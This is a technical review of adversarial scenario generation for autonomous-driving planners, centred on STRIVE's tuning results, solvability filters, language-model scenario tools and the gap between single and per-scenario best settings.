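They also attacked a second planner, called Replay, which simply repeats the human driver's recorded trajectory. Here they could compare STRIVE with a simpler generator, which they call Bicycle. It picks one adversary in advance and directly optimizes that vehicle's accelerations, without a learned traffic model. For the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision, the results were:

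| | STRIVE | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 83.5% | 73.4% |
| Adversary's acceleration | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
| Adversary leaves the road | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.72 m | 0.97 m |

In one scene from the videos that Rempe and colleagues published, the Bicycle adversary loops around for no apparent reason before it hits the ego vehicle. In STRIVE's version of the scene, the adversary slows down and causes a rear-end collision.

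The halved acceleration is good evidence for the learned model because it doesn't depend on STRIVE's measure of realism. The difference in solvability is weaker evidence, since the search for a way to avoid the collision runs inside STRIVE's traffic model for both methods. The comparison also provides little evidence about planners that react. Rempe and colleagues didn't run it on the rule-based planner because Bicycle, without the stand-in, has to estimate gradients by running the planner repeatedly, which made it about 40 times slower.

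### Filtering out collisions that teach nothing

If several cars box in the ego vehicle, it will crash under every planner setting, so the scenario can't help choose between settings. STRIVE checks for such cases with a second optimization. It keeps the other vehicles' trajectories fixed and adjusts the ego vehicle's latent vector to find a decoded trajectory that avoids all collisions, stays on the road and remains likely under the prior. The search extends two seconds past the end of the scenario so that a car about to hit something doesn't count as safe. If the search fails, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

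They checked this filter by running the tuning grid on both the solvable scenarios and the discarded ones. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the collision in a solvable scenario, compared with 11.8% in a discarded one, so the filter does remove harder scenarios. But 11.8% of 432 settings is about 51, and a collision is avoidable if even one setting avoids it, so the filter must have also removed some scenarios that would have been useful for tuning.

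It also errs in the other direction, because the search sees the whole scenario before it chooses a trajectory. Rempe and colleagues show a case in which the adversary hits the ego vehicle inside a roundabout, and the solution found is to not enter the roundabout. No driver would have had a reason to wait, since nothing looked dangerous yet. A scenario like this can mislead a tuning search into favoring a setting that makes the planner wait everywhere, because waiting works here.

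Collisions from behind usually result from a negligent driver in the following car, and they had the highest share of unsolvable cases. During the attack, STRIVE sets the softmin weight to zero for any vehicle behind the ego vehicle and penalizes such vehicles for hitting it. Some rear collisions still happen, for example when a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the planner brakes too, and a third vehicle hits the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues consider the rear collisions unrealistic and remove them before tuning on challenging scenarios. This keeps the search from favoring settings that brake too little, but tuning on the remaining scenarios doesn't penalize a setting that brakes needlessly hard in front of another car.

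Neither filter accounts for timing. Rempe and colleagues generated the scenarios by attacking the planner under its default and regular-tuned settings, then used them to compare all 432 settings. If the adversary only repeats its trajectory, another setting can avoid the collision by putting the ego vehicle somewhere else at the critical moment. At 10 m/s, running half a second earlier puts the ego vehicle five meters farther along, more than its own length. That setting might be no better at avoiding other collisions. Using many varied scenarios should average out some of this luck.

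### Could a driver who reacts have escaped?

Several generators from 2026 test solvability in ways that limit or avoid the foresight in STRIVE's search. The most careful test, in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires the ego vehicle to keep its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the first observable sign of the attack. That sign is a deceleration of more than 2 m/s² lasting at least 0.4 seconds for a car braking ahead, or a sideways movement of half a meter for a car cutting in. A collision is avoidable only if the ego vehicle can still escape after those 0.6 seconds, so staying out of the roundabout would not count.

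Even so, Zeng and colleagues' method calculates the escape using the attacker's future movements. They therefore added a check without that information, in which the ego vehicle simply brakes in its lane after the 0.6 seconds. Braking avoided the collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main test, which covered cars cutting in and cars braking ahead.

The check also shows that those scenarios were mild. None required braking harder than 2.0 m/s², about half of nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking, and the median was 0.5 m/s² when a car ahead braked. The generator makes the smallest change to the scene that satisfies the definition of an attack, so it tends to produce attacks that barely qualify. Zeng and colleagues can make them harder by requiring the lead car to brake to a standstill when the ego vehicle already needs a certain deceleration to stop behind it. When they set that deceleration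 to 4 m/s², the median braking required rose to 2.0 m/s², and the failure rate of a learned planner, Flow Planner, rose from 13% to 42% on the same 64 cases. The number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100, because fewer attacks are both hard enough to qualify and possible to avoid.

The choice of this severity value matters for tuning, because a scenario cannot help choose between settings if any moderately competent planner can avoid a collision in it, or if no planner can.

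*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) inserts an extra vehicle, the adversary, into a nuScenes scene and tries a range of responses for the ego vehicle that combine a change of speed with a sideways shift. It keeps the scenario only if the ego vehicle would crash on its recorded course and at least one response prevents the crash. The response can't begin before the adversary starts moving, so it mostly can't rely on knowing in advance what the adversary will do, though it can still begin before the adversary is an obvious threat. If no response works, the crash might still have been avoidable with a response outside the range.

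*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the ego vehicle had five meters of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The distance required to stop is $v^2/(2a) + 1.5$ meters with $a = 6.5$ m/s², or about 19 meters at 15 m/s. This rule of thumb is easy to apply but leaves out reaction time, and the paper calls the result weak evidence.

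*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tests more directly whether each generated scenario is solvable, by running an expert driving policy through it in closed loop. The result depends on the expert, since another policy might manage a scenario that this one fails. *SaFeR* (2026) aims to find every state from which perfect driving could still prevent a collision. In practice it estimates this set from simulated drives with a fixed policy, which finds only part of it. Like STRIVE's filter, both methods can reject scenarios in which a collision was avoidable.

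### Choosing the collision in advance

STRIVE finds whatever collision is easiest to cause, which is why so many of its scenarios are head-on. It doesn't let developers choose a type of collision, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* addresses this with a dataset, COLLIDE, and a generator trained on it. COLLIDE contains 8,586 collisions made from nuScenes recordings, balanced across five types: rear-end, lane change, opposite direction, junction crossing, and left turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The time to accident (the time left until the collision) ranges from 4.5 to 9 seconds.

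A program creates the dataset's scenarios by working backwards from the impact. It picks a moment on the ego vehicle's recorded path and calculates where another vehicle would have to be, and at what angle, for a collision of the chosen type. It then connects that vehicle's real starting position to the point of impact with a smooth polynomial curve. The program discards any curve that leaves the road or hits a third road user.

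The generator learns to do the same for new scenes. Given a collision type and a time to accident, it predicts which vehicle should attack and that vehicle's position and angle relative to the ego vehicle at impact. A polynomial curve again supplies the rest of the attacker's path. The method caused a collision in 81% of cases, compared with 25% for an adapted version of STRIVE. Of its collisions, 81% had the requested angle, compared with 68% for the adapted STRIVE.

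This comparison shows that planning backwards from the impact gives good control over the type of collision, but not that it beats STRIVE's full generator. The adapted version uses only STRIVE's traffic model, with the collision type and time as extra inputs. It leaves out the adversarial optimization, which causes the collisions. Without that optimization, a model of ordinary traffic will mostly produce ordinary traffic.

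The 81% is also for an ego vehicle that doesn't react. When three rule-based planners drove instead, their collision rates were 29% to 39%, compared with 21% to 25% on scenarios from the adapted STRIVE. Many of the collisions evidently disappear once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path.

COLLIDE's curves are smooth enough to be physically possible, but the method doesn't check whether a driver would have a reason to follow them, and the surrounding traffic doesn't respond to them. Nor does the method check whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. Its five collision types include rear-end collisions, which Rempe and colleagues remove. According to the paper, only a sideways maneuver can prevent rear-end and opposite-direction collisions. A developer who tunes on COLLIDE, as the paper does with a PDM planner, would do well to first filter out scenarios the ego vehicle can't escape.

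### Describing scenarios in words

Language models let users request a scenario in plain language. In *AGENTS-LLM*, a user might ask for a parked vehicle about 21 meters ahead, slightly left of the lane center. The language model receives the recorded scene as text and returns the new vehicle's position, heading and size. A second model can check the result and send it back for correction.

The researchers used this to recreate 50 scenarios that experts had edited by hand, including construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made five errors in the 50 scenarios, while two smaller models made 15 and 16. Typical errors were a vehicle at the wrong distance or off the road, or two crashed cars that overlapped far too much. In blind comparisons, nine experts rated GPT-4o's scenarios almost as highly as the handmade ones. The experts saw still images from above,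 so they judged the layout rather than how the traffic moved.

These scenarios are difficult. A version of PDM-Closed with wider sideways offsets scored 49.6 out of 100 on the GPT-4o set, compared with 90.8 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios. But many of these difficult scenarios test whether the planner can get around an obstacle, so they would be of little use in a search that counts only collisions.

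Other systems use the language model to create the dangerous situation. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Guo and colleagues, presents one such system, ScenGE. The model uses traffic regulations, driving-test questions and a list of typical crash situations to generate a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and writes it as code for the CARLA simulator. A second stage picks four of ten background vehicles and alters their paths to crowd the ego vehicle and block its view of the threat.

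Three learned driving agents collided in 82% of the ScenGE scenarios on average, compared with 75% of those from the strongest earlier method. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the ScenGE scenarios rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility.

The second stage is a problem for tuning because it deliberately removes the ego vehicle's ways out, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any check that at least one remains. Most of the collisions seem to have been avoidable. After training on ScenGE scenarios, one of the agents collided in only 3.1% of those on routes it hadn't seen. But that agent could learn entirely new behavior, unlike a rule-based planner with a few adjustable numbers. Blocking the view would also have no effect on STRIVE's planner, which has perfect perception.

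A language model can describe a danger convincingly without getting the geometry right, so some systems use another program to compute the exact motion. *AnchorDrive* (2026) has a language model play out the scenario and then regenerates the trajectories with a diffusion model. In Zeng and colleagues' method, the language model writes a formal specification of what the attacker must do, when the attack becomes observable and what counts as a safe response. A checking program returns faulty specifications for repair, and an optimizer then searches for trajectories that satisfy every condition.

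This worked in 152 of 698 attempts with six current language models. When the same models wrote the optimization goal directly as program code, 100 attempts succeeded. The advantage is uncertain because the comparison the researchers had fixed in advance showed a difference of only four percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. Formal checking does catch many mistakes. The 111 first drafts it rejected produced three valid scenarios when run unchanged and 15 after repair.

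The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 crash types that the available data could represent, though four of those 11 had only one. Failures often came from specifications that confined a crossing or turning attacker to the ego vehicle's own road, which makes the attack impossible. Junctions were difficult even with specifications written by the researchers. For vehicles turning across the ego vehicle's path, the success rate was 13% on nuScenes and at most 2% on a second collection of scenarios, compared with 73% for a car braking ahead on nuScenes. The low success rate at junctions is a drawback for tuning a planner that controls only its speed, because a small change in speed there can decide whether two cars collide.

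## What happens to ordinary driving when a planner is tuned on challenging scenarios?

Rempe and colleagues ran their grid search twice, first on regular scenarios only and then on regular and challenging scenarios together. They then compared the two winners on scenarios made from the nuScenes test set:

| | Tuned on regular scenarios | Tuned on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, regular scenarios | 4.6% | 6.0% |
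| Collision rate, challenging scenarios | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Speed at impact, regular | 4.59 m/s | 5.48 m/s |
| Speed at impact, challenging | 10.48 m/s | 13.88 m/s |
| Acceleration, regular | 1.96 m/s² | 2.29 m/s² |
| Acceleration, challenging | 2.26 m/s² | 2.50 m/s² |

The retuned planner collided a quarter less often in challenging scenarios but about 30% more often in regular ones. No choice of settings gets the collision rate in regular scenarios below 3.2%, so only the excess over 3.2% is avoidable, and that excess doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

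The 68.6% is useful only for comparing settings. It doesn't measure how often the planner crashes in dangerous situations generally, because the challenging scenarios all come from successful attacks on the planner, and Rempe and colleagues dropped those in which all 432 settings collide.

Collisions in challenging scenarios also became more severe, with the average relative speed at impact rising from 38 to 50 km/h. Part of this rise could be because the retuned planner mainly avoided low-speed collisions. But for that to explain the whole rise, the avoided collisions would have to have averaged about 0.3 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. The retuned planner must therefore have had some faster collisions than before.

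Impact energy grows with the square of speed. If every collision had happened at the average speed, the total energy would have risen by about 30% despite fewer collisions. A search that minimized impact energy might well have rejected this setting.

### Why the robust setting drives faster

Rempe and colleagues report that a planner tuned on near-crashes drives "too aggressively" in regular scenarios, rather than timidly as one might expect. They don't publish the values from either search, so it is unclear whether the speed limit, the acceleration limit or the risk threshold changed. Acceleration and impact speed both rose in ordinary traffic, which fits their description. However, the acceleration figure includes slowing down as well as speeding up, so harder braking would also raise it.

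This is probably because the planner can't swerve or change lanes, so it can only avoid a collision by slowing down or speeding up. The parameters Rempe and colleagues name include limits on speed and forward acceleration, but none on braking. If the car can brake equally hard under every setting, many settings will avoid the collisions that hard braking prevents, so those scenarios will have little influence on which setting is chosen. Scenarios in which the car has to move forward to get out of the way will have more influence.

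In this invented example, a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s while another vehicle approaches from the side. The car's planner predicts that the other vehicle will give way, so it accelerates to cover as much distance as it can. The other vehicle doesn't give way, and by the time this is clear, it is too late to brake. The other vehicle reaches the car's path after three seconds. The car's front enters the other vehicle's path at 40 meters, and the car must have covered 46 meters by then to be completely past.

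On another day, the same car is driving at 10 m/s, 30 meters behind a car going equally fast. The planner considers it safe to close the gap and accelerates for two seconds. The car in front then brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard 0.2 seconds later, when it next replans. The table shows the results for three settings from within STRIVE's search range:

| Maximum speed | Maximum acceleration | Distance after 3 s at the junction | Result at the junction | Result behind the braking car |
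|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | 36.8 m | Drives into the other vehicle | Stops with 18.5 m to spare |
| 20 m/s | 3.0 m/s² | 43.5 m | The other vehicle hits it | Stops with 7.8 m to spare |
| 20 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | 48.9 m | Gets past with 2.9 m to spare | Hits the car in front at 7.4 m/s |

Only one of the three settings gets the planner through the junction, and it is the only one that crashes behind the braking car. Braking early at the junction would have worked under all three settings, but the planner's rules did not trigger it. A stricter risk threshold might have done so, but it would also have made the planner brake for many drivers who do give way.

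*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a simulated case in which speeding up prevented a crash. A car with a learned planner was slowing down for a red light when a vehicle that had stopped at the side to let it pass pulled out, and the two collided. In another run, a second network corrected the planner's output for three short periods, and the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and got through with about half a meter to spare. The other vehicle repeated its recorded motion in both runs, so it couldn't have braked for a car passing right in front of it.

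Choosing when to go is difficult for other driving systems too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that the most frequent failures occurred when the autopilots it tested switched from a cautious policy to making progress.

### How many scenarios lie behind the percentages?

Rempe and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets, but the challenging set may have had about 35 scenarios. The two collision rates on challenging scenarios, 68.6% and 51.4%, equal 24 and 18 out of 35, and the 54.3% they report for a planner with two settings equals 19 out of 35. The smallest number of scenarios that gives all three percentages is 35, and the next is 70. A set of about 35 is plausible because 1,200 recorded clips had earlier yielded only about 136 collisions.

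With 35 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is about 52% to 81% for the regular-tuned planner and about 36% to 67% for the retuned planner. These intervals overlap considerably, but both planners drove through the same scenarios, so the scenarios in which their results differed are more informative. The published rates are consistent with the retuned planner avoiding six collisions and causing no new ones, or avoiding nine and causing three. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven would occur only 3% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second.

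Zeng and colleagues publish such intervals for learned planners, and their results show how much the number of scenarios matters. In four generated scenarios with a vehicle turning across the ego vehicle's path, Diffusion Planner's failure rate was 50 percentage points higher than in the original scenes, with an interval of 0 to 100 points. Under harder braking, Flow Planner's failure rate rose by 29 points across 64 matched cases, with an interval of 18 to 38 points.

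The evidence that ordinary driving got worse is even weaker. The smallest test set that fits the regular collision rates, including the 3.2% minimum, has 216 scenarios. In a set that size, the regular-tuned planner would have collided in 10 scenarios and the retuned one in 13. Even if the retuned planner had collided in the same 10 plus three more, two equally good settings would show a difference that clear a quarter of the time by chance.

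Some of the extra collisions may also be artifacts of log replay. These artifacts become more likely as a faster planner gets further ahead of the recorded human driver.

The 17% rise in acceleration is probably better evidence of a change in ordinary driving than the few collisions are, because it is fairly large and is averaged over the whole test set. It is more direct evidence of a rougher ride than of danger.

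### The missing attack on the retuned planner

The challenging scenarios came from attacks on the default and regular-tuned settings, and Rempe and colleagues report no attack on the retuned planner. The comparison is therefore uneven, because an optimizer arranged some of the traffic to hit the regular-tuned planner but none of it to hit the retuned planner.

The average success rate of 29.8% across all settings suggests how large this effect could be. That average includes scenarios in which every setting collided, which the test set leaves out. If these made up 40% of the total, the average setting would have avoided about half of the remaining collisions, close to the retuned planner's 48.6%. The true share is unpublished, but it may be large, because every setting collided in most of the head-on scenarios, and head-on collisions were the most common type. Much of the improvement from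 68.6% to 51.4% could therefore be a gain that almost any setting would show because it was not the one under attack.

A new attack would probably also target different weaknesses. In the original scenarios, the adversary often had to reach a car driving at moderate speed. Against a faster car, the adversary may only need to brake in front of it, as in the invented example. Under such an attack, the retuned planner's collision rate could be lower than the regular-tuned planner's, about the same, or higher.

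Some later work on learned planners does include a test of this kind. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trained a planner against adversarial simulated traffic, then tested it against an adversary not used in training. The planner's average reward rose by 0.012, and the average over its worst results rose from 0.866 to 0.910. It also made slightly better progress in normal traffic. The gains are modest, but they can't come from the planner learning to avoid one particular set of attacks.

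### Results with other rule-based planners

*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* comes closest to repeating the experiment. After a grid search over a PDM planner's IDM parameters and scoring weights, the collision rate averaged over the five collision types fell from 33.4% to 30.5%. The drop is much smaller than in STRIVE, partly because the test included collisions that were unavoidable under any setting. The paper doesn't report how the tuned planner performs in ordinary traffic, so it can't be used to check STRIVE's result there.

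The paper reports a different change in behavior after tuning on scenarios from the adapted version of STRIVE. The planner changed lanes more often, which supports the idea that STRIVE's planner became aggressive because it could not move sideways.

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) found no loss in ordinary driving after tuning Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The tuning started from eight simulated scenarios in which Apollo crashed, broke a traffic law or got stuck. For each scenario, a language model used images of the failure and the moment just before it to write short rules that change the planner's parameters under certain conditions. One rule sets new following and yielding distances whenever a vehicle is less than 10 meters ahead.

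Sun and colleagues then tested these rules on 269 scenarios covering everyday city driving:

| | Original Apollo | With the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 9 | 8 |
| Journeys completed | 244 | 253 |
| Average speed on the three maps | 2.6 to 4.1 m/s | 2.8 to 4.6 m/s |
| Average acceleration on the three maps | 0.38 to 0.43 m/s² | 0.44 to 0.50 m/s² |

As in STRIVE, the repaired planner drove faster and accelerated harder, but it did not have more accidents, and its smallest distance to other objects increased slightly on all three maps. Sun and colleagues explain that it sped up only when nobody was nearby, and that it completed more journeys partly because it stayed far enough behind stationary vehicles to drive around them. So higher speed and acceleration are not always signs of dangerous driving.

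This does not directly contradict STRIVE, because most of the new values apply only in particular situations, while STRIVE's retuned setting applies everywhere. The rules were also less specialized for emergencies, since only two of the eight original failures were collisions. The number of accidents could hardly have fallen much further, because Sun and colleagues blame the remaining ones on other road users.

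*ROCAS* (2024) describes a method that finds a small change to a driving system's parameters that would have prevented a given accident. The search also keeps the new trajectory close to the original, since otherwise it could prevent any accident by setting the car's speed to zero. The changes it found for Apollo made the planner more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others. To avoid a truck skidding on a wet road, the method raised a safety buffer from 0.1 to 1.0 meters. In another case, Apollo braked hard for two stopped vehicles although it had room to pass between them, and the method cut the sideways margin from 0.6 to 0.2 meters. So whether a robust setting is cautious or aggressive depends on the accidents in the tuning set.

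All of the changed settings succeeded more often than the originals in 200 further tests. These tests were slight variations of the original runs, so they show that the repairs don't depend on exact positions and speeds, but they provide little evidence about ordinary driving. *SafePlanner* (2026), which looks for bugs in Apollo's planner, warns that adjusting parameters to fix some types of bug risks causing failures in scenarios that worked before.

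### Results with learned planners

Learned planners can lose far more of their ordinary driving ability. Guan and Li tested one on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many of them unusual or hazardous, and it collided or left the road in 244. For comparison with their own method, they retrained it by conventional reinforcement learning, using only scenarios in which it had driven unsafely. The retrained planner drove safely in 45.5% of the 244 but unsafely in 40.5% of the 1,464 scenarios it had previously handled safely. The total number of unsafe scenarios rose from 244 to 726.

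In the scenarios that were already safe, the retrained planner scored higher for efficiency and lower for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The change resembles STRIVE's move toward aggressive driving but is much larger. The training set contained no scenarios that the planner already handled well, and training could change every weight in the network. STRIVE's search kept the regular scenarios in the pool and was limited to 432 settings, all of which limit speed and acceleration.

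Mixing in ordinary data seems to prevent most of this damage. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) trained a planner on both kinds of data and used knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The planner's collision avoidance improved by 30%, and it kept its original performance on ordinary recordings. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that planners that work directly from camera images also largely kept their normal driving performance after training on dangerous scenes.

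In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), two learned planners became safer after training against an adversary but drove less efficiently, which is the trade-off one would expect. When such training has a downside, it isn't always more aggressive driving.

Performance in ordinary and dangerous traffic can also diverge without training on dangerous scenarios. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) compared two learned planners and found that the one that drove better in normal conditions lost more of its score under attack. These planners can at least respond differently to an attack than to ordinary traffic, because a network's output depends on the whole scene. STRIVE's search, by contrast, had to find one set of parameter values for both.

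## How much could be gained by choosing the setting separately for each scenario?

STRIVE's grid search must choose one setting for all traffic. To see how much performance this loses, a developer can compare that setting with a hypothetical planner that uses whichever setting turns out best in each scenario.

Both figures come from the same rollouts. As before, $c(\theta, s_i)$ is 1 if the ego vehicle collides in scenario $s_i$ under setting $\theta$, and 0 otherwise:

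$$R_{\text{single}} = \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\theta, s_i), \qquad R_{\text{per}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\theta} \; c(\theta, s_i)$$

$R_{\text{single}}$ is the lowest collision rate that any one setting reaches. $R_{\text{per}}$, the per-scenario best, is the average across scenarios of the lowest outcome in each. Since every outcome is 0 or 1, $R_{\text{per}}$ is the share of scenarios in which all settings collide.

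In this invented example, a developer has run three settings through five scenarios, and 1 stands for a collision:

| Scenario | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Lowest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collision rate | 40% | 40% | 60% | 20% |

A developer who needs a single setting would choose A or B, either of which gives a collision rate of 40%. Choosing the best setting for each scenario would halve that rate to 20%, because only scenario 5 ends in a collision under all three settings. A and B would be enough, because C doesn't prevent any collision that occurs under both.

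Choosing the best setting for each scenario can never give a higher collision rate than using the best single setting throughout. In each scenario, the lowest outcome is at most A's outcome, because A is one of the settings, so the average of the lowest outcomes is at most A's average. The gap between the two rates is the share of scenarios in which the best single setting collides and some other setting doesn't. If A is the best single setting, the gap comes from scenario 1.

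### Ordinary traffic in STRIVE

The planner that Rempe and colleagues tuned for regular scenarios collided in 4.6% of the regular test scenarios. Choosing the best of the 432 settings separately for each scenario would have lowered that rate to 3.2%. With these settings, choosing per scenario could therefore reduce the collision rate in ordinary traffic by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Part of the gap between the regular-tuned planner and the best setting for each scenario may come from choosing the setting on one set of scenarios and testing it on another, rather than from using a single setting. The regular-tuned setting performed best on the 800 tuning scenarios, but a different one may have collided less often on the test scenarios. The numbers are also small. If the test set had 216 scenarios, the smallest size that fits the published rates, the regular-tuned planner collided in ten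 of them and every setting collided in seven, so the whole gap is three scenarios.

Rempe and colleagues call the 4.6% "close to optimal". That is a fair description of the search, since about 70% of the remaining collisions happen under every setting. It would overstate the quality of the driving, though, because "optimal" here means only the best that this planner can do with these 432 settings.

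Rempe and colleagues give two reasons why some collisions remain even with the best setting for each scenario. Replayed traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, and some rollouts start with the ego vehicle off the lane graph, which the planner can't handle reliably. More realistic traffic would remove the first kind of collision. The second kind is partly due to the planner, and a planner that could find its way back to a lane might avoid it. The paper doesn't report how many collisions each cause accounts for.

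Simulations built on nuPlan recordings have similar collisions. Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 at-fault collisions that their planner Mosaic still had on Val14 and judged ten unavoidable for any planner. Five of those ten scenarios began in or just before a collision, and the recordings for the other five contained phantom or flickering objects that the simulator treated as real.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. It attributes 20 to simulation failures, again bad starts and objects that appear suddenly, and eight to errors by simulated drivers, such as running a red light. Only 13 were clear mistakes by the planner, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

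Scenarios that end in a collision under every setting can't change which setting a grid search selects, but they make improvements look smaller. Lowering the collision rate from 4.6% to 3.2% would remove every collision that a better choice of setting could have prevented, even though the drop looks modest.

### Dangerous traffic in STRIVE

Choosing the best setting for each challenging test scenario would reduce the collision rate to zero, because Rempe and colleagues discarded every scenario in which all 432 settings collided. Even the planner tuned on both kinds of scenario collided in 51.4% of the scenarios that remained.

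This does not mean that better choices could prevent all these collisions. Suppose again that in 40 of every 100 generated scenarios, the planner collided under every setting. With those scenarios put back, choosing the best setting for each scenario would still leave collisions in 40%, and the planner tuned on both kinds would collide in about 71%. The gap would shrink from 51 points to 31.

Even so, the contrast with ordinary traffic is probably real. In ordinary traffic, most collisions that happen under the best overall setting also happen under all the others, and the settings perform about equally well. In the challenging scenarios, different settings fail in different scenarios, and no single setting comes close to avoiding all the collisions that at least one setting avoids.

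### Why hindsight flatters the planner

The result of picking the best setting for each scenario is an upper bound, because finding that setting requires running all 432 settings to the end of the scenario and seeing which ones crash. A real planner has to choose a setting while the other car still looks harmless, and whether it can recognize danger in time is a separate question.

The bound also depends on the size of the grid. Adding a setting, however bad, can only lower the per-scenario best or leave it unchanged. Suppose the developer in the example adds a setting D that collides in scenarios 1 to 4 but happens to avoid a collision in scenario 5. D's collision rate is 80%, the highest of the four settings. The best single setting still collides in 40% of scenarios, but the per-scenario best drops from 20% to zero.

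With many settings, luck alone can do this. If the scenarios were so hard that each setting had only an independent 5% chance of getting through each one, a single setting would collide in 95% of them. Choosing the best of ten settings for each scenario would lower the collision rate to about 60%, and choosing from 100 would lower it to below 1%.

STRIVE's settings are not independent, because neighboring settings on the grid produce similar driving, so the real effect must be weaker. But this kind of luck clearly exists in its challenging scenarios, where the car can escape the adversary merely because a setting puts it somewhere else at the critical moment.

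Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, describe this bias for programs that contain random steps. Evaluators commonly run each program once on a problem and keep the best result. That makes a hindsight choice among them look better than it is, because it rewards the program that had a lucky run. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) uses a definition without this flaw, in which the ideal choice is the program with the best expected result on the problem:

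$$s^*(i) = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,m(i,a)\,]$$

Here $m(i,a)$ is the quantity to minimize when running program $a$ on problem $i$, for example the running time. For a planner, a developer could make twenty copies of each scenario with slightly different starting positions and speeds, and pick the setting that collides in the fewest copies. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. In the example with the 5% flukes, the luckiest of 100 settings would still avoid a collision in about four of the twenty copies, giving a per-scenario best collision rate of about 80%. Running the chosen setting on new copies would give the true rate of 95%.

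### The same comparison for other software

Cameron and colleagues work on algorithm selection, where researchers routinely make this comparison. The field deals mainly with solvers, programs for hard combinatorial problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Different solvers do well on different problems. Researchers call the solver with the best average performance the "single best solver", and they call choosing the best solver for each problem in hindsight the "virtual best solver". According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), the gap between the two indicates the most that could be gained by choosing a solver for each problem.

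That gap can be very large. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that the virtual best solver was on average 31.8 times as fast as the single best solver on the 2017 problems scored by running time. The competing selection programs, which had to choose without hindsight, did considerably better than the single best solver but worse than the virtual best.

Researchers therefore also report how much of the gap a selector closes. In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), a neural network that chose among solvers for the round-trip problem closed 66% of the gap in one test, measured by the length of the routes. It closed 44% on average when measured by how the chosen solver ranked among the others, excluding problems on which the single best solver was already about as good as any. The paper separately counts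 cases where the selector does worse than the single best solver.

For STRIVE's regular scenarios, the share of the gap closed would be $(4.6 - r)/(4.6 - 3.2)$, where $r$ is the collision rate, in percent, of a planner that chooses its setting for each scenario. A rate of 4.1% would close a little over a third of the gap. With 216 test scenarios, the drop from 4.6% to 4.1% is a single collision, so the measure would be nearly useless on a test set of this size.

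*ASlib* (2015), a library of test problems for selectors, picks the single best solver on the same data as the virtual best. The same approach for STRIVE would be to find the setting with the fewest collisions on the test scenarios and compare its collision rate with the 3.2%. This would separate the collisions added by using one setting for every scenario from those added by picking that setting on other scenarios.

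*Automated Algorithm Selection* gives two conditions for large gains: the solvers must complement one another, and informative features that are quick to compute must indicate which solver suits a problem. STRIVE's settings seem to complement one another mainly in dangerous traffic. The second condition is harder to meet there than for solvers, because the whole problem is available before a solver starts, whereas a planner has data only on what the other cars have done so far.

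### Choosing more than once per scenario

The per-scenario best assumes one setting for the whole scenario, so a planner that changes settings partway through could do better. A planner might need to speed up early in a scenario and be cautious later, and no fixed setting would do both.

Mosaic shows that this can matter, although it chooses between two whole planners, PDM-Closed and the partly learned FlowDrive*, rather than between settings. Le Large and colleagues tested it on Val14 and on interPlan, a benchmark by Hallgarten and colleagues that alters nuPlan recordings to create 80 difficult scenarios, ten each of eight types. From the scores they publish for each type, one can calculate what a developer would get by picking the better planner for each type in hindsight:

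| | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two planners | 93.4 | 44.1 |
| Better planner for each scenario type, in hindsight | 93.7 | 49.6 |
| Mosaic, choosing at every time step | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Mosaic beats the hindsight choice on both benchmarks without using hindsight. This doesn't show that it beats the per-scenario best, which would allow a different choice within each type and score higher than the middle row. Mosaic does beat the per-scenario best on one type, the ten scenarios with crashed cars blocking the road. Both planners scored zero in all ten, so the per-scenario best is also zero, while Mosaic averaged 29.8.

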